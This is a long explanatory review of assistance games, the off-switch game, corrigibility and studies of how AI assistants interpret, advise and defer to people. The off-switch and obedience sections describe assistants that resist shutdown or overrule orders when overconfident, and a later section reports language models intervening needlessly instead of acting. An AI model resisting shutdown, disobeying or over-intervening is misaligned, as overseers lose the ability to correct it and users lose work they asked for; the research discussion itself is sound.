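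Laidlaw and colleagues based their simulated person on recordings of five people building houses, half the time with a human helper, so they did not have to decide whether people are literal or pedagogic. Simulated people who only maximised reward were unrealistically fast. After three minutes they had finished about 80% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. A model that combined planning with imitation of the recordings reached 26%, and the researchers used it to train the assistant.

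More recent work applies assistance games to language-model assistants that can ask questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that generates guesses about what the user might want, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time. In a test on household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often calculated that asking first had no advantage.

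The users in that test were role-playing language models, which may be a poor substitute for real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares assistants trained with role-playing models to assistants trained with simulators that had learned from real users. The learned simulators produced better assistants. A larger model improved the results further for learned simulators but made no significant difference for role-playing ones.

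## A person who presses the off switch

Some wrong guesses about what a user wants are acceptable if the user can correct the assistant afterwards. Pressing an off switch is the most basic correction. If an assistant dismissed the press as a mistake, the user could not correct any of its other errors. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an assistant has a reason to let someone switch it off.

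The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. The assistant has an action in mind but doesn't know how much the human would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for her decision. If it waits, she either allows the action or presses the off switch. Being off is worth 0 to both of them.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e.

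| | Probability | Act at once | Wait for her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is good | 0.6 | +10 | 10 × (1 − e) |
| The action is bad | 0.4 | −10 | −10 × e |
| Average | | 2 | 6 − 10e |

Waiting is worth 6 if she never errs and 5 if she errs one time in ten. It is better than acting at once as long as her error rate, e, is below 0.4.

The same threshold appears in what a press tells the assistant:

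```
P(bad | press)  =  0.4 × (1 − e) / (0.4 × (1 − e) + 0.6 × e)
```

If she errs one time in ten, the action is bad with a probability of 86% after a press. At an error rate of 0.4, good and bad are equally likely after a press, and above that rate the action is probably good. This threshold matches the one for waiting because waiting changes the outcome only when she presses. A press replaces the action's value with 0, which helps on average only if the action was more likely bad than good. At 0.4, a press is still weak evidence, since it raises the probability of a bad action from 40% to 50%. It stops being evidence only at 0.5, where she is as likely to press when the action is good as when it is bad.

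More generally, if the assistant thinks the action is good with a probability p of at least one half, and the stakes are equal, it should wait when

```
e < 1 − p
```

The assistant's chance of being wrong if it acts is 1 − p, so it should defer to anyone who errs less often than that. An assistant that is 99% sure will defer only to people who err less than 1% of the time. If the true probability that it is right is only 60%, it will still overrule someone who errs one time in ten, and get 2 on average instead of the 5 it would get by deferring.

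When the stakes are unequal, an assistant can think a press is probably a mistake and still do better by accepting it. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, and the human errs 30% of the time. After a press, the action is still 89% likely to be good, but its average value is about −2, so staying off is better.

### How errors depend on the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a Boltzmann-rational human, who rarely errs when a lot is at stake. If she errs 30% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, she errs about once in 4,800 decisions when it is worth 100 or −100. On this model, an assistant has little reason to dismiss a press as a slip when the stakes are high. But the model doesn't cover mistaken beliefs, which can be as common when the stakes are high as when they are low.

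When the assistant's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

```
σ² × (how closely her decision tracks the value)
    −  |μ| × P(she overrules the assistant's best guess)
```

The first term is what the assistant gains because her decisions aren't random, and the second is what it would lose if they were as random as lightning striking the switch. An assistant that is certain of the value has a variance of zero and gains nothing from her decision, so it will wait only for someone who never errs. This is sometimes appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

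An assistant that knows too little about what people want can't choose useful actions, so designers can't solve the problem by making assistants as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the assistant was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding uncertainty beyond that made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

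### When obedience loses value

The off-switch game does not specify how the assistant learns what the human wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares an assistant that always obeys with one that learns from a series of orders and can decide whether to follow each one.

If the human is perfectly rational, always obeying is the best policy. If she isn't, an assistant with an accurate model of her does at least as well as an obedient one in every round, and better overall, by working out what she wants. To do better it must sometimes disobey, since following every order can't produce better results than the orders allow. In the long run it follows only the orders that are best for her. When she makes more errors, the assistant eventually gains more over obedience but takes longer to learn what she wants, because her orders are noisier evidence.

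These results depend on the model being right. A wrong beta makes no difference if the assistant picks the aims that make her orders most probable, but it can matter if the assistant also has prior expectations about her aims.

It is worse if the assistant's model of the user leaves out something she cares about. Suppose an assistant assumes that developers care only about security and speed, and version 2.3.4 of a library is better than 2.3.1 on both. No weighting of the two makes 2.3.1 the best choice, so the assistant will refuse to pin it, however often the developer asks. If the model also includes compatibility, the request makes sense and shows that the developer cares about compatibility.

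Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Assistants with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Assistants with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for an assistant to detect that its model is missing something. The assistant obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen to follow each one if that had been the only order it had seen. With a good model, it would nearly always have chosen to follow them. If it often would have chosen not to, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped when features were missing from the model and did no harm in the long run when none were. They conclude that assistants should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side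 of obedience for now.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

So far, the human has known the value of the action and could be wrong only through poor judgement. But a careful person can also press the switch because she lacks a fact that the assistant has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant writes code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

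| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without describing the code, she should refuse when she has version 1.0, because the average payoff is −1. Half of these refusals block code that would have worked. Her refusals are rational, but an assistant that saw only the results might think they weren't.

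Always asking in this way is worth 1 on average. The pair does better, at 1.75, if the assistant asks only about code for version 2.0 and runs the other kind without asking. But if it can tell her which kind of code it has written, she can make the right decision every time, which is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, always deferring to the human is one of the best policies when the assistant can tell her everything it has observed.

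Always deferring is also among the best policies if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. The assistant never needs to defer if it already knows everything relevant that the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often, although it never lowers their payoff if both play as well as possible. Letting the assistant send messages to the human can also make it defer less often if the range of possible messages is limited.

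These results concern the best policies for a shared payoff, and Garber and colleagues warn that such a payoff may leave out part of what people want. They also don't know how often their surprising examples would occur in practice.

The human may also need to interpret the assistant's decision to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. Taking an item from the shelf has an average payoff of −840, but the payoff would have been 430 if the shelf were sound. The operator can't see the damage and thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem. She would stop the robot only if she thought the chance was above 34%.

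If she learns nothing from being asked, she will tell the robot to go ahead. Asking would then only lower the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If she takes the question as a sign of trouble, she stops the robot. Her inference is forward induction with the roles reversed, since a robot that knew the shelf was sound would have no reason to accept that loss.

### An assistant that is sure of its model

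An assistant that is certain it understands what someone wants can explain every correction as a mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that this can happen even when the assistant is uncertain about some of what she wants. In Carey's example, it chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth

```
2 − 52θ,   where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability
```

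Only the human knows θ. One time in ten, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty assistant then values the risky action at either 2 or 54, and prefers it either way. Learning θ from her would not change its choice, so it has no reason to follow an order to shut down. In 5% of cases, the fault occurs when θ is 1, and she loses 50. Her average loss from these cases is 2.5, which is more than the 2 she could gain at most from the game.

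A related objection is that if an assistant defers only because it is uncertain, it will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. If it has learned the wrong thing by then, corrections will no longer change its behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.

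Defenders of the approach reply that an assistant that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. If it has become sure of something false, they blame starting assumptions that ruled out the truth. This seems right, but safety then depends on choosing those assumptions well, and Carey doubts that designers can foresee everything that might matter.

To have a reason to defer, the assistant must be uncertain about the person's aims but trust that her choices reflect them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an assistant that took every combination of aims and errors seriously would never become sure what people want. That uncertainty alone would give it no reason to defer, since a press could equally well come from someone who always chooses what she doesn't want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly notes that deference weakens if the assistant is overconfident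 or the human is irrational. *Human Control* (2023) gives stricter conditions that would guarantee that an assistant in such a game shuts down when it should. Among them, the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the assistant must know what she has observed.

### Choices between things that are hard to compare

A person can also look error-prone because the assistant's model of her preferences is too simple. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that people often have several aims and no fixed way of trading them off. Their preferences are then incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor consider the two equally good.

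Suppose a developer is choosing between a fast library, which scores 10 for speed and 0 for simplicity, and a simple one, which scores the reverse. Each time she has to choose, she gives speed a weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and simplicity the rest. She picks the fast library three times in four. An assistant that is sure her true weight is 0.6 values the fast library at 6 and the simple one at 4, and thinks she errs a quarter of the time. It expects 5.5 from letting her decide and 6 from deciding for her, so it overrules her even though she hasn't made a mistake.

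Benavoli and colleagues point out that the usual way of training language models on human preferences creates this problem, because people have to pick one of two answers even when they can't rank them. They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and having the assistant keep a separate score for each aim. Neither library is better on both scores, so the assistant has no basis for calling either choice wrong. They prove that, for a rational person with several aims, no alternative to deferring is ever better on every score.

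Even if a person's preferences are incomplete, an assistant that is certain of all her scores and thinks she sometimes errs has no reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the importance of uncertainty with 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned the preferences of a person with a single aim from 30 noisy choices. Assistants that kept only their best guess about her preferences never deferred, while those that also estimated their uncertainty sometimes did. Separate scores also have a drawback, because an assistant that can't rank two options can't recommend one of them.

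### Giving the switch priority

Another response to the objection is to make the assistant shut down when ordered, whatever it thinks of the person pressing the switch. In Carey's example, if the assistant always obeys a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the assistant chooses the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 to her on average. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that it works even if the assistant's model of human aims is wrong.

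Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by ranking the assistant's goals. The assistant compares options first by whether they comply with the human's instruction about shutdown, and considers the value of the task only to break ties. A fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown order wouldn't be enough, because enough tasks could outweigh it. For example, eleven tasks worth 10 each would outweigh a bonus of 100. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a related framework by Nayebi that also doesn't depend on uncertainty about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to make an assistant with any goal accept shutdown, whereas the off-switch game assumes that the assistant is already trying to give people what they want.

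A strict priority suits a shutdown order because the order is clear. It works less well for a vaguer rule such as "do not kill", which could forbid driving because every trip carries some risk of a death. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build such a priority into a real system. The system also has to be safe once it is off, an assumption built into the game by giving that outcome a value of 0. Switching off an aeroplane's autopilot, for example, is safe only if a qualified pilot is there to take over.

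## Advising a chess player who will not follow the best line

An assistant that is fairly sure a choice is a mistake still has to decide what to suggest instead. The best option may not be the right suggestion, because its value can depend on later steps that the person won't get right.

Suppose a chess player is about to push a pawn carelessly, which would leave them with a 45% chance of winning (ignoring draws). They have two stronger moves. Sacrificing a knight wins by force, but only if they find a difficult move on the next turn. Exchanging queens gives a smaller advantage in a position that is easy to play, and this player would win from it 60% of the time. If they find the difficult move 30% of the time and otherwise win only one game in ten, then

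```
P(win after the sacrifice)  =  0.3 × 1  +  0.7 × 0.1  =  0.37
```

Recommending the sacrifice, which is the best move, lowers the player's chance of winning from 45% to 37%, while recommending the exchange raises it to 60%. The sacrifice is the better advice only if the player would find the difficult move more than 56% of the time, or if the assistant can name that move when the time comes, in which case the player wins every game.

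### Planning for the player's next moves

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, turn this idea into a method. They define two quantities for a position s and a move a:

```
V(s)     =  expected result if the player carries on as usual
Q(s, a)  =  expected result if the player makes move a, then carries on as usual

gain from suggesting a  =  Q(s, a) − V(s)
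```

V is a forecast of how the game will go, not the player's opinion of the position. A perfect player always chooses the move with the highest Q, so no suggestion can help them. For anyone else, advice would help wherever their usual move has a lower Q than the best one. If the player in the example is certain to push the pawn, V is 0.45, so the exchange gains 0.15 and the sacrifice loses 0.08.

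If the assistant can step in only once per game, it should suggest the move with the highest Q, in the position where the gain is largest. During a live game it can't know which position that will be, so it has to weigh the gain available now against the chance of a larger gain later. If it can step in more often, Q is only an approximation, because it assumes the player gets no further help. Narayanan and colleagues use it anyway and have the assistant step in whenever the gain exceeds a threshold.

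To estimate V and Q, they trained a neural network on 256 million positions from online games. Given a position and a player's rating, the network predicts the player's move and the result of the game. They took 500,000 positions from games by players rated between 800 (near-beginners) and 2400 (very strong players) and simulated what would follow from different moves. The moves with the highest Q won more often than the players' own moves and those of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. The advantage over Stockfish was more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2400, who are better at following up an engine's moves.

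For simulated players rated 800, the method beat Stockfish even when choosing up to half of the moves, but for those rated 2400 it did so only when choosing up to 5%. An assistant that chooses most of the moves can follow up its own sacrifices, so it has less need to allow for the player's weaknesses.

These simulations are biased towards the method because the same network chose the moves and played the rest of the game. Narayanan and colleagues therefore recruited 20 people from chess clubs, who played 600 games. Each game began just after one of three moves: Stockfish's choice, the method's choice or a typical human move. Among players rated below 2000, the method's moves led to significantly better results than either alternative. In the weakest group, the advantage over Stockfish's moves was more than 35 percentage points.

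That figure is so large because the researchers picked positions where they expected an advantage of at least 20 points. In ordinary positions, they would have needed tens of thousands of games to detect the difference. The study is good evidence that the best move can be bad advice, but not that this happens often. The network also predicted the same 20-point advantage for the strongest group, but those players did equally well with both kinds of advice. An assistant that underestimates its user this way may withhold a better option that the user could have managed.

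### When the user takes only some of the advice

The players in that study could not refuse the suggested move. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) considers users who can, and shows that good suggestions may leave them worse off than no help.

In one example, a user first goes left or right. Going left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. Without help, the user goes left, and would choose at random if they reached the second choice. The assistant recommends the best plan, going right twice, and the user accepts each suggestion with probability α.

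1. With probability 1 − α, the user rejects the first suggestion, goes left and gets 0.5.
2. With probability α, they accept it and reach the second choice. If they accept the next suggestion too, they get 1. If they reject it, they choose at random and get 0 on average. Reaching the second choice is therefore worth α.
3. The overall average is

```
(1 − α) × 0.5  +  α × α
```

| Chance of accepting each suggestion | Average reward |
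|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.74 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The advice does harm when α is between zero and one half. A user who ignores all of it loses nothing, but one who listens occasionally may follow the assistant into a risky position and then stop listening. For such users, the assistant should recommend going left at the start. Dieckow and Murena prove that if an assistant knows how a user behaves and how often they accept suggestions, it can always choose advice that leaves the user at least as well off as they would be alone.

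In practice, an assistant has to estimate both from what the user does. Dieckow and Murena use Bayes' rule, with

```
P(user does a)  =  α × (1 if the assistant suggested a, otherwise 0)
                   +  (1 − α) × P(user would have done a anyway)
```

This formula keeps the assistant from overestimating its influence on the user. For example, the assistant might be unsure whether a user accepts 80% or 20% of its suggestions. If the user follows a suggestion they had only a 10% chance of choosing alone, the odds of the higher rate over the lower one are multiplied by about 2.9. If they had a 90% chance of choosing it anyway, the odds are multiplied by only 1.07.

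Dieckow and Murena tested the method on simulated users walking around a grid, where some landmarks attracted them and others repelled them. When users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, an assistant that learned about them did significantly better than one that always suggested the best step, and about as well as one that knew the users from the start. In a separate test, advice worsened most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often users would accept it. When the assistant could also stay silent, it saved its suggestions for critical moments as users became less willing to accept them.

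### Pointing to the problem without solving it

An assistant can also draw attention to a decision without recommending anything. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of help in full games of chess. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held master titles. In some games, an action signal showed the player the best move at critical moments. In other games, an attention signal marked those moments as important but left the player to find a move. The players also played some games without help.

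Both signals led to better results than no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over their next moves. Attention signals improved those later moves too. Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after an action signal the "uncharted waters" effect, and attribute it to players putting in less effort and losing their train of thought.

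Narayanan and colleagues tested a different explanation. Their players started each game after the chosen move, so they hadn't thought about it in any of the three conditions. The differences came from how hard the resulting positions were to play. An action signal can both put players in a harder position and let them skip the thinking that would have prepared them for it. A player who finds a move after an alert has at least thought about what comes next.

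An alert helps only players who can find a better move. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals (recommended moves) from attention signals (alerts) alone, while weaker players got less. Weaker players most need to be told what to do, but they are also least able to follow up an engine's move. Suggesting a simpler move, as Narayanan and colleagues propose, is a reasonable compromise. Poulidis and colleagues add that action signals may be better when time is short, as when a pilot has to avoid a collision.

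Attention signals are also safer if the assistant has misjudged the situation. A player who is deliberately letting a child take the queen, to encourage the child, loses only a few seconds reading the signal. Likewise, the developer who pins version 2.3.1 could read a note that 2.3.4 fixes a bug and still keep the pin.

The best help for today's game may not be the best for learning. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week field experiment with more than 200 chess-club students, all of whom received alerts at critical moments and feedback after they moved. The two groups differed only in that one had a button to reveal the best move at any time. Students with the button improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those without it. The gap was concentrated in positions that were difficult for the students but within their reach. Students with the button also played fewer training games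 and asked for more help over time, even though they recognised the risk of relying on it too much.

Both groups had alerts and regular coaching, so the experiment can't show how much players learned from the alerts. It does show a drawback that the value-aware method leaves out, since V and Q measure only the result of the current game. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may keep players away from positions they need to learn from.

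### Learning the goal while giving advice

In chess, the assistant can usually assume that the player wants to win. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) describes an assistant for people whose goals and biases it does not know at the start. "Zero-shot" means the assistant has never seen the person work on the problem before. It makes suggestions of the form "have you considered doing this?", and the person decides.

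The assistant's model of the person has two steps. The person first picks an option by the Boltzmann rule, then compares it with the suggestion:

```
P(accepts)  =  1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (value of suggestion − value of own choice)))
```

With a beta of 2, a person accepts 88% of suggestions that seem one unit better and 12% of those that seem one unit worse. These values are the person's own estimates, which depend on their goal and on any bias in how they see the problem. After each response, the assistant updates its beliefs about the goal and the bias. It can infer both despite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it has a list of possible goals and a model of possible biases.

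In one test, the task was to plan a day trip from a list of 100 places. The simulated tourists differed in their interests and in how much they minded paying for admission. About half had an anchoring bias: they refused to consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski compared the assistant with systems that learned the tourist's goal and then made the decisions themselves. From 18 interactions onwards, tourists who received advice had significantly better trips. An assistant that worked out whether a tourist had the bias was more helpful than one that assumed everyone did or one that assumed nobody did.

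The other test was about deciding how much of three products to make when demand is uncertain. The simulated managers tended to overestimate or underestimate demand. Over 50 rounds, the average rewards were:

| Who made the decisions | Reward |
|---|---|
| The manager, without help | 123.7 |
| The assistant, after watching the manager's first 10 decisions | 165.6 |
| The manager with advice, and sometimes the assistant | 175.0 |
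| The manager, with advice | 185.5 |
| An assistant that knew the manager's goal from the start | 187.6 |

In the day-trip test, the assistant learned only slightly more about people's goals by advising than by the other methods. De Peuter and Kaski think advice worked better mainly because people could ignore it when it was bad, whereas a bad decision by the assistant took effect at once. This protection depends on people recognising bad advice. The simulated people usually did, and they made decisions as the assistant's model assumed, so the results may overstate how well advising works with real users.

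### What a refusal means

When someone rejects a suggestion, the assistant may have misread their goal, or the person may not have seen how the suggestion would serve it. Suppose a tourist rejects the assistant's suggestion of a museum across town. They may dislike museums, in which case they would accept any museum 10% of the time. Or they may like museums but be anchored to their current route, in which case they would never accept a distant one but would accept a nearby one 80% of the time. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the refusal favours anchoring by odds of only 10 to 9.

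The assistant can learn more by suggesting a museum near the route. If the tourist accepts, the odds rise to about 9 to 1 in favour of anchoring. If they refuse again, the odds are about 4 to 1 that they dislike museums. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant considers what it can learn from a reply when it plans, so it values suggestions that different kinds of people would answer differently. In the day-trip test, people rejected fewer suggestions as the assistant's estimate of their goal improved.

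When a user's goal is clear, rejecting advice is more likely to be a misjudgement. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When expert advice fails to reduce the productivity gap*, asked players at chess tournaments to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their answers after seeing another player's. Weaker players lost more than stronger ones by keeping their first answer after seeing good advice.

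But those players only had to judge a position, not play it out. Someone who turns down the knight sacrifice may understand the goal and the advice but know they won't find the difficult move that has to follow. Repeating the suggestion won't help with this hidden reason for refusing, but the assistant could show them the follow-up move. If they then accept the sacrifice, that move was probably what they were missing. If they still refuse, they may not trust themselves with the moves after that, and the assistant should suggest the exchange of queens.

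## What language-model assistants do with puzzling requests

Most of the assistants described so far had explicit assumptions about people, such as a list of possible goals or a formula for how often someone accepts advice. A language model picks up its assumptions during training and nobody writes them down, so researchers have to infer them from how the model predicts, interprets and responds to what people do.

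Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". The OpenAI Model Spec says that OpenAI's models should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. Both documents leave the model to judge which reading fits, so how well the guidance works depends on how well the model understands people.

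### Gambles, candies and electric shocks

An early test used choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave models 9,831 such problems that people had already answered. The models were from 2024 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting someone's choice, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that gamble. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers came closer to what the people had done. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

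The models overestimated how rational people are even when they predicted what proportion would choose each gamble. This is a fairer test than predicting single choices, which can make a forecaster seem to expect more rationality than it really does. If 60% of people prefer one gamble, the best prediction for any one person is that gamble, even if the forecaster knows that 40% will choose the other. An assistant that overestimates people's rationality in effect assumes too high a beta, so it will tend to see a reason behind a mistake.

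The second test ran in the other direction, from choices to preferences. The models compared 47 choices and judged which showed a stronger liking for a particular candy. For example, picking it over two other candies together shows a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings. The correlation fell to 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the candies.

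People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so they may not notice when an assistant reads too much into a choice. The candy test compares the models' inferences with people's inferences, not with what the choosers wanted, so it can't show whether the models or the people were right.

### Guessing a fraction of the average

In the number-guessing game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and everyone picks at random, the average is about 50 and the best number is about 33. A player who expects the others to work this out picks 22, and further steps of the same reasoning lead down to 0. A guess therefore gives some idea of how much reasoning a player expects from the others.

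In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 16 versions of the game that people had played in earlier experiments, collecting 50 answers from each model per version. The models usually picked lower numbers than people had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says the models played "too smart" and lost.

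However, the winning number is itself below people's average, so a model can pick a lower number than people do and still be right. The table adds the best number to pick against 17 people with the average that the original experiments found:

| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Best number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
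| Undergraduates, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduates, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audiences, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

By this measure, Llama overrated people every time, but both GPT models underrated them in three of the four games. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents, so some of the guesses may come from playing a character rather than from a belief about the other players.

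With only two players and a fraction of two-thirds, the lower number always wins, so 0 can't lose. The models missed this, as most people do, and their guesses averaged between 18.7 and 26.0 against a first-year economics student.

The models adjusted their guesses to the descriptions of their opponents. With a fraction of one-half, Claude Sonnet 4's guesses averaged 5.4 when the prompt said the opponents scored high on a test of careful thinking, and 21.0 when it said they scored low. Information about a particular user may therefore matter more than an assistant's general view of people.

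Newer models are not clearly better at this game. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models play it against records of real people. GPT-4.1, from 2025, won 17% of sessions, Claude Opus 5 won 16% and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. How good these figures are depends on the number of players in each session, since ten equally skilled players would each win 10% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also found that leading general-purpose models understate how much people differ. Across nine kinds of prediction, the models' answers varied only 53% to 70% as much as people's did. An assistant that believed people were this alike would mistake unusual tastes for errors. If people's answers follow a bell curve, about one in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the average. An observer who expects 53% of the true spread would expect only about one in 6,000 to be that far out.

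But the narrow spread doesn't prove that the models make this assumption. Best guesses about individuals always vary less than the individuals do, because the guesses leave out everything the forecaster can't know about each person. Training on behavioural data improved two models' match to the spread of human answers much more than it improved their predictions of individuals. The improvement in individual predictions is more relevant here, because an assistant has to interpret one user at a time.

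There is less evidence on how models interpret signals in games. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) studies language models that send each other numbers before playing four games, including the stag hunt. Like the coin-toss treatment in Wrocław, one control replaces the chosen messages with random ones, to separate the effect of a signal from the effect of seeing a number. But these models play only against each other, and no published test seems to show how a language model interprets a person who turns down a sure payoff.

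### Knowing what someone wants without acting on it

Someone who shows an assistant a birdhouse they have just built may want it to acknowledge the achievement or to look for flaws. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether six small open models registered the difference and whether they acted on it. The study used pairs of messages. Both messages in a pair ended with the same words, and only the sentence before those words showed what the sender wanted.

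Kwon trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity just before they replied. In all six models, it identified what the sender wanted almost perfectly when the message was explicit, even with phrasings absent from its training data. When the sender only implied it, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present, the classifier was still right 87% to 95% of the time. A classifier given only the words did no better than chance on the explicit messages and reached 65% on the implied ones.

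Yet three of the six models gave unwanted feedback to between 35% and 43% of the people who wanted recognition, and the other three to between 7% and 18%. In one model, Kwon strengthened the internal pattern for "wants recognition", which raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%. An explicit instruction worked about as well.

So an assistant that ignores a signal may still have registered it. If a developer writes that they have finally got their build working and the assistant replies by suggesting five upgrades, training may have made suggestions its default. We don't know how common this is among the assistants most people use, because Kwon's six models were small and outsiders can't examine the internal activity of the leading models.

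### Asking when there is no need

A model can also notice that information is missing and then ask for it unnecessarily. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested this on problems with exact solutions. The problems involved allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment, and matching people so that no two would rather be with each other than with their partners. The right response depends on what the missing information could change:

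- If some option is acceptable however the missing information turns out, the model should act.
- If every possibility has a workable option but no single option suits them all, it should ask the question that settles the matter.
- If no option meets the constraints, it should propose the cheapest permitted change to them, along with an option that would then work.

Suppose three friends ask an assistant to choose an apartment by adding up their rankings, with the lowest total winning. Ana ranks the north apartment first but hasn't said how she ranks the east and west ones. If Ben and Carl also rank north first, it wins however Ana ranks the other two, so the assistant should choose it. If Ben ranks them east, west, north and Carl ranks them west, east, north, Ana's answer decides between east and west, so the assistant should ask her. If all three apartments are over budget, asking Ana about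 her ranking won't help.

The main test had 4,320 problems in matched pairs. Both problems in a pair had the same kind of gap or constraint, but only one of them required the model to ask a question or propose a change. The errors of two leading models were very uneven:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude 5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong decisions | 321 of 4,320 (7.4%) | 551 of 4,320 (12.8%) |
| The model should have acted | 303 of 2,160 (14.0%) | 468 of 2,160 (21.7%) |
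| The model should have asked or proposed a change | 18 of 2,160 (0.8%) | 83 of 2,160 (3.8%) |

Both models nearly always recognised when they had to intervene, and most of their errors came from intervening when they could have gone ahead. An assistant makes the same error if it asks the developer why they pinned version 2.3.1 when every likely answer would leave the pin in place.

A model can't do well on the matched pairs by always being cautious. If it intervened every time, it could get half the decisions right but would fail every pair. GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right in 86% of pairs.

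In a further test with 540 pairs, Li and colleagues removed some superficial clues to the right decision and compared two versions of each prompt. One version spelled out exactly what the reply had to contain, which raised the share of pairs that GPT-6 Astra got right from 77% to 98%. Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved. The problems were identical in both versions, so much of the needless intervention came from how the prompt described the reply. A model's apparent overcaution may therefore depend on its instructions.

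Unclear instructions also explain some of the models' failures to back up a correct decision. GPT-6 Astra recognised all 720 cases in which the constraints had to change, yet none of its replies passed the full check, because they all left out an entry that the checker required but the prompt did not consistently specify.

These problems are easier than real requests in one respect, because the assistant is told what is unclear and given asking as one of the possible responses. None of them involves a user who is wrong about the situation.

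### When the instruction is incomplete or mistaken

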